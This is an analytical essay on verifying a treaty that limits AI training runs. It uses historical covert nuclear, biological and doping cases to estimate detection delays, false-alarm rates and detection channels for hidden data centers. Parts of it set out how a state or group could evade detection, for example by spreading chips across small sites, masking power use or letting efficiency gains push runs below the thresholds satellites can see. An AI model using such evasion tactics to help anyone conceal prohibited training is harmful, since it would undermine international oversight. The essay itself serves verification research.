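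UN inspectors returned to Iraq that November. On March 7, 2003, the IAEA's director told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. He also said that documents describing Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded within two weeks. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991, and it found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The war killed nearly 4,500 American troops and, by most estimates, well over 100,000 Iraqis.

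Iraq's history made the error easier to make. Its government had hidden weapons from inspectors before, so analysts could interpret a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment. Iraq had also secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991, which left it with little proof that they were gone.

The "yellow rain" accusation did less harm, but it damaged trust in American warnings about Soviet germ weapons, and those warnings turned out to be justified. In September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced physical evidence that Soviet-backed forces had used fungal toxins as weapons in Southeast Asia. Refugees from Laos had described yellow material falling from aircraft, followed by illness and death. The physical evidence at that point was a leaf and stem from Cambodia on which a laboratory had found the toxins.

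Other laboratories, including the US Army's, tested many more samples and mostly found no toxins. The yellow spots were largely pollen. Matthew Meselson and the bee expert Thomas Seeley concluded that the spots were droppings from wild honeybees, and in 1984 they saw showers of these droppings in Thailand. The US government never withdrew the accusation, and some researchers still think the refugees' symptoms point to an attack.

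### Why most alarms about a rare violation are false

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare enough. Suppose inspectors screen 10,000 data centers with a test that flags 90 percent of violators and 1 percent of lawful sites. If ten sites are violators, the test flags nine of them and about 100 lawful sites, so only about 8 percent of the alarms are real.

In general, if r is the share of sites in violation, d the chance of flagging a violator and f the chance of flagging a lawful site:

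share of alarms that are real = (r × d) / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

A second test of the same quality helps a great deal if inspectors act only on sites that both tests flag, as the last column shows.

| Violators among 10,000 sites | Real alarms after one test | Real alarms after two tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 48% | 99% |
| 10 | 8% | 89% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 45% |

The improvement depends on the two tests making independent errors. Before the Iraq war, American agencies received nearly 100 reports about Iraqi germ weapons, but these amounted to one piece of evidence because they all came from Curveball, the engineer who later admitted lying.

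Requiring more proof also means missing more violators, because each added test misses some. Requiring two tests instead of one would reduce the share of violators caught from 90 percent to 81 percent. A high standard of proof may be one reason underestimates have been so common.

### Why governments keep quiet

Once a government is confident of a violation, it still has to decide whether to tell anyone. When Nixon met Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, in September 1969, he agreed to keep quiet about Israel's nuclear weapons, and Israel in return neither announced them nor openly tested one. His adviser Henry Kissinger thought the United States could not make Israel give up the weapons, and had written that summer that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". American officials feared that Arab states would ask for Soviet nuclear protection, and that countries such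 as India and Japan would be less willing to give up the nuclear option.

*The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) builds a general theory from such cases. Publicizing a violation can make the violator back down, but it can also lead other countries to break the rule, either because they feel threatened or learn that cheating is common. The theory predicts that a government will hide another country's violation if it cannot reverse the violation and expects others to follow. Otherwise, it will share what it knows.

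The paper tested this prediction on 13 secret nuclear programs, including some outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and found that all 13 fit. It found that the United States hid what it knew about five: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990. However, the paper defines publicity broadly enough to include private warnings to other governments, and the researchers assigned the categories themselves. The Iraqi case is also questionable, since Hymans writes that Western intelligence did not know about Iraq's project until the 1991 Gulf War.

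Alliances may also explain the pattern. Carnegie and Carson doubt that alliances explain all of it, because India and Iraq were not American allies, but they accept that the United States had several reasons to stay silent about Pakistan.

Some evidence suggests that the fear of imitation is justified. Kaplow found in a 2022 study that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were more likely to pursue weapons after a period with more violations. But secrecy can also weaken a treaty, because members who know that the best-informed government sometimes hides violations are no longer reassured by its silence.

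Governments also stay silent to protect their sources. An accusation can reveal which official is a spy or which telephone line is tapped. Sokolski notes that protecting sources on A.Q. Khan complicated early public discussion of Pakistan's program. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that an international agency can help by receiving intelligence confidentially and acting on it. They find that governments shared more intelligence with the IAEA once it became better at protecting secrets.

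### WADA and the first Russian tips

An agency that receives good information may still lack the power or the will to use it. WADA received Vitaly Stepanov's first tip about Russian doping in February 2010. In December 2012, the Russian discus thrower Darya Pishchalnikova emailed WADA a description of organized doping. *The New York Times* reported that WADA forwarded her message to sports officials instead of investigating. WADA announced an investigation only in December 2014, about two weeks after German television broadcast the Stepanovs' evidence.

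In its defense, WADA says that it had no authority to run its own investigations until a revised Code took effect in January 2015, and that passing the Stepanovs' information to the Russian authorities would have put the couple in danger. The second point is convincing, because Russian officials were running the scheme. The first is less convincing, because Jack Robertson, then WADA's chief investigator, told ProPublica in 2016 that the agency's leaders had been reluctant to investigate until press coverage forced them to.

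### Who could judge an accusation about AI

No international agreement bans covert AI training, so nobody has the authority to judge an accusation of it. The United States and China could raise a suspicion through the channel for AI incidents that they agreed on in September, but neither would have to accept the other's account. Either could also veto action in the UN Security Council.

The dispute over DeepSeek's chips suggests what would happen after an accusation of secret AI training. American officials did not publish evidence for their accusation, and no neutral body could examine the data center or the records.

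A treaty could copy the IAEA's process, in which inspectors report their findings to a board of 35 governments. The board decides whether a state has broken its obligations and can refer the case to the UN Security Council. This partly separates fact-finding from politics, but governments still vote on the outcome.

### What evidence a government could share

A government that learned of a hidden data center from a spy could give inspectors only the address. The inspectors could then collect their own evidence from commercial satellite images, power measurements and a visit, without knowing how the government had found the site. Records copied inside the data center would show more about the training run, but sharing them could expose the person who copied them.

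Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers intelligence sharing critical to verification but risky for both intelligence agencies and inspectors. In 1999, news reports revealed that the United States had used UN inspections in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi government. A similar discovery under an AI treaty would give a country good reason to refuse inspectors.

A falsely accused government would need a way to clear itself, but it might refuse to reveal its most advanced models or military work. Tamper-proof records of how much computing each site had done would help, if the government had kept them from the start.

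### Responding before the model is finished

Under MIRI's assumptions, 100 H100s could finish a prohibited training run in 117 days. Few past responses to covert programs were that fast, even after outsiders had specific evidence.

| Case | Evidence | First major result | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| South African test site | Soviet warning, August 1977 | South Africa denies planning a test, August 1977 | Under a month |
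| Libya | Seized centrifuge parts, October 2003 | Libya renounces its weapons, December 2003 | 11 weeks |
| Syria | Israeli photographs, spring 2007 | Israel bombs the reactor, September 2007 | About 5 months |
| South Korea | American assessment, March 1975 | South Korea suspends talks on buying a reprocessing plant, January 1976 | 10 months |
| Russian doping | First tip to WADA, February 2010 | WADA announces an investigation, December 2014 | 4 years 10 months |
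| Iran | Exposure of Natanz, August 2002 | First UN sanctions, December 2006 | 4 years 4 months |

Only the first two took less than 117 days. South Africa faced pressure from several powerful governments at once, and Libya was already negotiating. A secret project in the United States or China would be much harder to stop by such means. Sanctions would probably come too late, and cutting off chip sales would not affect chips already running. Sabotage or a military strike could be fast enough, but either might start a war between nuclear powers.

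Governments could save time by agreeing on the first steps in advance. A treaty could require a country to admit inspectors within a few days of a credible alarm, and could count refusal as a violation. Inspectors could then act before they had proof. If ten of 10,000 sites were in violation and inspectors relied on a single test, they would make about 12 visits for each violator found, which is affordable. Military strikes based on the same alarms would hit 11 lawful data centers for every one in violation.

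## How long secrecy lasted, compared with the length of a training run

A government can respond to a hidden project only after someone finds evidence of it. In 15 hidden projects that outsiders eventually uncovered, the median delay before they found evidence was five to six years. Recent large AI training runs have often taken up to about three months.

If past delays were a reliable guide, outsiders would have about a 4 percent chance of detecting a 117-day run before it finished. The time a developer spends getting chips and building a site adds to that chance. Inspectors with good access could also work much faster than the people who uncovered past programs.

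### Delays in 15 known cases

The delay in this table is the time from the start of the hidden work until an outsider first had specific, correct evidence of it. The delay is given as a range where the start or the evidence is open to dispute.

| Hidden effort | Work began | First specific evidence | Public exposure | Delay in years | Main channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | March 1975, when the ban took force | October 1989 | 1992 | 14 | Defector |
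| Iraqi nuclear program | 1982 | June 1991 | July 1991 | 9 | Inspections |
| Iraqi biological weapons | 1985–88 | Early 1995 | February 1995 | 7–10 | Mixed: purchases, defector |
| Iranian nuclear program | 1985 | August 2002 | August 2002 | 17 | Mixed: opposition group, satellites |
| Libyan nuclear program | 1970–97 | October 2003 | December 2003 | 6–33 | Spies |
| Syrian reactor | 2001 | Spring 2007 | September 2007 | 6 | Mixed: spies, satellites |
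| North Korean plutonium | 1980–89 | 1992 | 1993 | 3–12 | Samples |
| North Korean centrifuge hall | April 2009 | November 2010 | November 2010 | 1.6 | Disclosure |
| Israeli reactor at Dimona | 1957–58 | Late 1960 | December 1960 | 2–3 | Mixed: informants, aerial photographs |
| South African nuclear program | 1974–77 | August 1977 | August 1977 | 0–19 | Satellites |
| South Korean nuclear program | 1970 | March 1975 | By 1978 | 5 | Unclear |
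| Gene-edited babies | March 2017 | April–November 2018 | November 2018 | 1.1–1.7 | Disclosure |
| Russian doping | About 2011 | December 2012–December 2014 | December 2014 | 2–4 | Insiders |
| Armstrong's cycling team | 1998 | 2004 | 2004 | 6 | Insiders |
| The steroid THG | About 2000 | June 2003 | October 2003 | 3 | Mixed: coach, drug tests |

The ranges are widest where people disagree about what to count. Libya's project dates from 1970, but it didn't receive its first centrifuges until 1997. Satellites exposed South Africa's test site within three years, but the first specific evidence of finished bombs was the president's announcement in 1993. In the Russian case, Vitaly Stepanov's first tip came before the period investigators later documented, so the count starts instead with an athlete's email in 2012.

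The median duration of secrecy is five years if we use the shortest figure for every case and six if we use the longest. The average varies more, from 5.5 to 9.6 years, because a few very long cases pull it up.

The 11 weapons projects took a median of six to ten years to uncover, compared with about three years for the other four cases. This is consistent with governments being better able to keep secrets, although Russian officials ran one of the other four schemes.

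### Which channels came first

The next table groups the same cases by which channel supplied the first specific evidence and which supplied conclusive evidence. Several of these classifications are debatable. For example, the table counts the opposition group that exposed Iran's plant at Natanz as an insider source, although the group never publicly established where its information came from.

| Channel | First specific evidence | Proof |
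|---|---|---|
| Insiders, informants and spies | 7: Soviet Union, Iran, Libya, Syria, Russian doping, Armstrong, THG | 3: Syria, Dimona, Armstrong |
| Inspections, samples and drug tests | 2: Iraqi nuclear program, North Korean plutonium | 5: Iraqi nuclear program, Iran, North Korean plutonium, Russian doping, THG |
| Disclosure or admission | 2: North Korean centrifuge hall, gene-edited babies | 5: Soviet Union, Iraqi biological weapons, North Korean centrifuge hall, South Africa, gene-edited babies |
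| Purchases | 1: Iraqi biological weapons | 1: Libya |
| Satellites | 1: South Africa | 0 |
| Mixed or unclear | 2: Dimona, South Korea | 1: South Korea |

Insiders and spies were the leading source of early evidence, but the median delay in their seven cases was six years. Inspections and admissions more often supplied proof, usually after someone else had identified where to look or had pressured the government.

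Satellites rank low partly because the table lists each case under only one detection channel. In Iran and Syria, satellite images helped analysts identify a site after another source led them to it. A large AI site would be easier to recognize than Syria's disguised reactor, so satellites could rank higher for AI.

### What the 15 cases leave out

The table is a small sample of fifteen cases. It includes only programs that outsiders found, so any program that is still secret is missing. It also leaves out Taiwan, Pakistan and Yugoslavia because the date of the first specific evidence is unclear.

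Those unknown programs could greatly change the result. If there were five more, each hidden for longer than any known case, the median for all 20 would be between 6 and 11 years. If there were 15 such programs instead of five, the median would be at least 17 years.

The table can't include programs that are still secret, such as any that began in 2005 and haven't been found, so it may also make recent detection look better than it is. If Libya's project is counted from 1997, all seven efforts that began in that year or later came to light within about six years. Better satellites and inspections may be part of the reason.

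These figures can also overstate the delay, because intelligence agencies do not always reveal when they learned of a program. American and British spies had been inside the A.Q. Khan network for several years before the seizure of Libya's cargo, so the true delay in that case may be shorter.

### How long a developer is exposed

A researcher at Epoch AI, commenting on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, said recent large runs lasted up to 90 days and gave Meta's Llama 3 as an example. Epoch AI finds that training time for notable models has grown by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010.

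Developers have little reason to start a very long run, since a run started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake it. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) concluded that large runs would probably last less than 14 to 15 months. Epoch AI has since estimated the economic limit at about nine months, and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027.

Parshall applies a simple formula from this research:

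longest useful run = 1 / (g₁ + g₂ + g₃)

Here g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the yearly growth rates of computing power per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending, expressed as natural logarithms. At present these grow by factors of about 1.37, 3 and 3.5 a year:

1 / (ln 1.37 + ln 3 + ln 3.5) ≈ 0.375 years, or 4.5 months

Under a treaty like MIRI's, Parshall assumes much slower growth, of 6 percent, 50 percent and 3 percent:

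1 / (ln 1.06 + ln 1.5 + ln 1.03) ≈ 2 years

A treaty that slowed AI progress would therefore make secret runs worthwhile at about five times the present length.

Preparation can take longer than the run. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas needs about two years of construction and a few thousand construction workers, though Abilene is far larger than most violators would need. xAI says it got the first 100,000 chips at its Memphis site running in 122 days by moving into an existing factory.

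Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year of preparation. The rule describes a company's whole stock of chips, so it only roughly indicates how long one site would take to prepare.

Preparing a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would take 4 to 24 months and training would take about 4 more, so the site would be exposed to detection for about 8 to 28 months.

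### A constant-rate model

The simplest way to turn past delays into a probability is to assume that the risk of detection never changes. If L is the average delay in years, then:

chance of detection by time t = 1 − exp(−t / L)

If L is eight years, the chance of detection is about 6 percent within six months and 22 percent within two years. Eight years is only an illustration, but it fits the record fairly well. It lies within the range for the average delay, and it implies a median of 5.5 years (8 × ln 2), which is between the five and six years in the known cases.

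The table shows how the result changes if L is half or twice as long.

| Time exposed | L = 4 years | L = 8 years | L = 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 days | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| 6 months | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| 9 months | 17% | 9% | 5% |
| 2 years | 39% | 22% | 12% |
| 28 months | 44% | 25% | 14% |

Inspectors would need to discover projects after about 11 weeks on average to have a 90 percent chance of catching one within six months. No case in the record was discovered that quickly, except possibly South Africa's test site.

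Detection also has to leave time for a response. If stopping a 117-day run took 11 weeks, as long as the response to Libya took, the evidence would have to arrive within the first 40 days. With an L of eight years, the chance of that is 1.4 percent.

The 15 cases are roughly consistent with the model. It predicts that outsiders would detect about three of the 15 within two years, and the actual number is between two and five, depending on the dates used. Such a small sample could fit many other models equally well.

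In reality the risk is not constant. It rises when workers dig foundations or a buyer places a large order, and may fall once the building has a roof. The methods of detection change as well. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model nuclear secrecy as a race between two scores:

relative advantage = ability to hide − ability to detect

The simulations start with a score of 20 for a government's ability to hide a weapons program and 50 for the ability to detect one. AI and other commercial technology then steadily improve the ability to hide. Detection improves in jumps, because governments have tended to invest in it after a crisis, as they did after the discovery of Iraq's program.

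Allison and Herzog say the index is a way to organize the argument, not a forecast. The starting scores are arbitrary, but there is good historical evidence for the pattern that detection improves after failures. This pattern suggests that the first violator of an AI agreement might face weaker detection than later ones.

### Why several channels add up to less than they seem to

Under the constant-rate model, the detection rates of independent channels add. Suppose insiders alone would expose a project after 10 years on average, and purchase records alone or satellites alone would each take an average of 20 years. The combined rate is 1/10 + 1/20 + 1/20 = 1/5 a year, so the average delay with all three is five years.

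For probabilities, the equivalent formula is:

chance that at least one channel succeeds = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If four independent channels each had a 20 percent chance of detecting a secret project, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 59 percent. But a government that controls its territory can often weaken all four at once by watching its staff, altering electricity records, closing its airspace and refusing inspectors.

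Suppose the government has a 50 percent chance of blocking all four channels, and each channel has a 40 percent chance of succeeding otherwise. Each channel still succeeds 20 percent of the time on average, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 44 percent. If the government has a 75 percent chance of blocking all four, and each channel otherwise has an 80 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 25 percent.

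In the worst case, the weaker channels succeed only when the strongest one does, so the combined chance of detection equals that of the strongest channel alone.

### Three hidden training runs

The next table applies this reasoning to three kinds of violator under an agreement that limits large training runs. Each figure is a rough judgment of the chance that a channel produces specific evidence before the run ends. The last two rows are calculated from the two formulas above, and a realistic figure lies between them.

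| Channel | Company, one large site | State-protected large site | Many small sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders and spies | 10–60% | 5–40% | 5–60% |
| Purchases | 0–10% | 5–30% | 5–40% |
| Satellites and power data | 30–90% | 20–70% | 0–20% |
| Inspections | 30–90% | 0–20% | 40–95% |
| Accidents and disclosure | 1–10% | 1–5% | 1–5% |
| All channels, if independent | 56% to over 99% | 29–90% | 46–99% |
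| All channels, if they fail together | 30–90% | 20–70% | 40–95% |

In one scenario, a company has 100,000 H100-equivalents in a single declared data center and disguises a prohibited training run as permitted work. Its own government enforces the limit. Preparation and training take about six months.

If 300 people knew about the run, the highest leak rate among the three exposed secrets in the earlier model would give a 4 percent chance of exposure in that time. The rate from Armstrong's cycling team would give 57 percent. The cycling team is the better comparison because AI researchers can resign and talk to reporters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges whistleblower programs and staff interviews likely to be effective. Purchase records would add little evidence, since the company bought its chips openly for a lawful site.

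The upper end of the power estimate is close to the result of simulated tests, in which a meter caught 87 percent of the best-disguised runs within a day. The lower end allows for readings from real data centers being harder to interpret.

The most important assumption is that inspectors have their own meters and can get inside. Without those two channels, the combined chance of detection would fall to between 11 and 68 percent, even if the other channels were independent.

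**A state protecting a large site.** A government hides the same number of chips at an undeclared site for up to 28 months. The constant-rate model with an L of eight years gives a 25 percent chance of detection in that time, slightly below the range for independent channels. The estimates in that range are higher because a 130 MW site is more conspicuous than most past weapons plants.

The government could choose loyal staff and punish leaks. At the highest leak rate from the earlier model, 300 people would have a 16 percent chance of exposing the project over 28 months, and foreign spies might increase that chance.

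Large chip purchases would be harder to detect than their size suggests. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and news reports contain evidence of nearly 300,000. If the median is right, outsiders have evidence for less than half of the smuggled chips, and they seldom know which project received them.

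The evidence can also arrive late. American prosecutors announced charges over the alleged Supermicro scheme in March 2026, about a year after the largest known shipments. They value the entire scheme at $2.5 billion (Fortune, 2026), which would buy about 80,000 H100-equivalents at $31,000 each, nearly enough for the whole site. The company's co-founder has pleaded not guilty.

Satellites are the best hope of finding a secret data center. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that only 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 MW, few enough for an intelligence agency to examine one by one. The estimate probably misses some sites, especially in China. A government could also hide the chips in a tunnel or beside heavy industry. But Parshall counts only about 50 US industrial sites that use enough electricity to conceal even a 32 MW cluster, and most large countries probably have a limited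 number of such sites.

The result therefore depends mainly on whether analysts can recognize the site as an AI data center. If construction took 24 of the 28 months and the risk of detection stayed constant, about six in seven detections would come before training began. Other governments would then have much more time to respond than if they noticed only the training run. A state that reused an existing building, as xAI did, would remove most of that extra time.

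Suppose a private group wants to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in two years by spreading it over many small sites, while the country's government tries to find them. By Parshall's estimate, the group would need 131 sets of 16 H100s, or about 2,100 chips, which would cost roughly $65 million.

The group would need a host for each set of chips, as well as technicians, electricians and internet providers. Most of these people could believe they were helping with an ordinary server business. If 150 people understood the project, the chance of a leak within two years would be about 7 percent at the highest leak rate in the earlier model and 81 percent at the cycling team's rate.

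Small purchases can leave records. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to find 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million. It also used trade data to trace 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. But a group that bought its chips before the agreement took effect could avoid this kind of search.

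Electricity records would expose a careless operator. Sacramento's municipal utility once flagged customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW, and a 16-chip site uses about seven times as much. The estimate in the table is low because it assumes the group hides each site behind the meter of a much larger business.

Most of the chance of detection would then come from random inspections. The top of the range, 95 percent, assumes 2,650 visits a year by inspectors who always recognize hidden chips. With 1,000 visits a year and a 50 percent chance of recognizing the chips, the figure falls to 43 percent.

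The main assumption behind these figures is that the government wants to find the chips. If it were running the network itself, electricity data and inspections might contribute almost nothing to detection.

The size of the run matters nearly as much. A run that barely violates MIRI's draft needs two groups, and the same 2,650 visits a year would have less than a 5 percent chance of success against them.

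### Published forecasts of hidden computing power

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts, has estimated how much computing power a state could hide. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, proposes a US-China agreement that would delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

The central estimate, as quoted in a reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, is that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". This assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both countries act competently.

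Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The hidden share of that total would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 chips. If each matched an H100, they could complete 10²⁷ operations in six weeks to 19 months. A violator could therefore exceed even the most permissive proposed limit using chips that, according to the forecast, outsiders would miss.

The forecasters are less worried about this than readers might expect from the numbers. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, they expect the two governments to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. They calculate that a project with the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Reaching that point is much harder than training one prohibited model.

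Tracing 98.5 percent would require better records than outsiders have now. In the count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, researchers could connect 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips (78 percent) to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million (5 percent) unaccounted for. Governments with access to sales records might do better, but they could know who owns a chip without knowing where it is.

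The forecasters describe "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and say that members of the team had different intuitions. Their estimate measures how many chips a state could hide at the start, not the probability that outsiders would discover the project later, so it cannot be compared directly with the table of scenarios.

### Research that needs few chips

All of these estimates concern large training runs, but the more important secret work could be research on better algorithms, which may need very little equipment. Scher cites a study that found researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher calls computing on that scale "effectively undetectable".

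Eight H100s draw about 13 kW with cooling, as much as 11 American households. The chips could perform 10²¹ operations, roughly the amount in the study, in a day and a half. Both the number of chips and the amount of computation are below the limits in MIRI's draft, so only its separate ban on certain research would make the work illegal.

As with biological weapons, inspectors would learn little from the equipment and would have to rely mostly on people and documents. A team of ten would have only a 5 percent chance of a leak in a year, even at the cycling team's high leak rate.

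Scher suggests search warrants, because researchers usually keep notes on their ideas and experiments. Scher also suggests sting operations in which investigators pretend to recruit for a secret project. Both methods require a suspect. For surprise inspections abroad, Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, though no member has ever used that right.

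Small experiments are probably not enough to test a secret team's ideas. Scher notes that practitioners often see ideas succeed in small tests but fail in large ones. Other research found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. A secret team would therefore need more chips to check its best ideas, which would make it easier to detect.

Still, secret research could make the eventual training run much easier to hide. The table starts with a run that needs 100,000 H100s and shows how many it would need after several years of algorithmic improvement, if it took the same amount of time. The faster rate of improvement is the recent trend, and the slower one is the rate Parshall uses for a world with a treaty like MIRI's.

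| Years of progress | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 chips, 130 MW | 100,000 chips, 130 MW |
| 2 | 11,000 chips, 14 MW | 44,000 chips, 58 MW |
| 4 | 1,200 chips, 1.6 MW | 20,000 chips, 26 MW |

At the recent rate, the run's power use would fall in less than three years below 10 MW, the minimum that satellites can reliably detect. At the slower rate, it would still be above 10 MW after six years. A ban on large runs that allowed research to continue could therefore become impossible to enforce by satellite within a few years, even if every country obeyed it at first.
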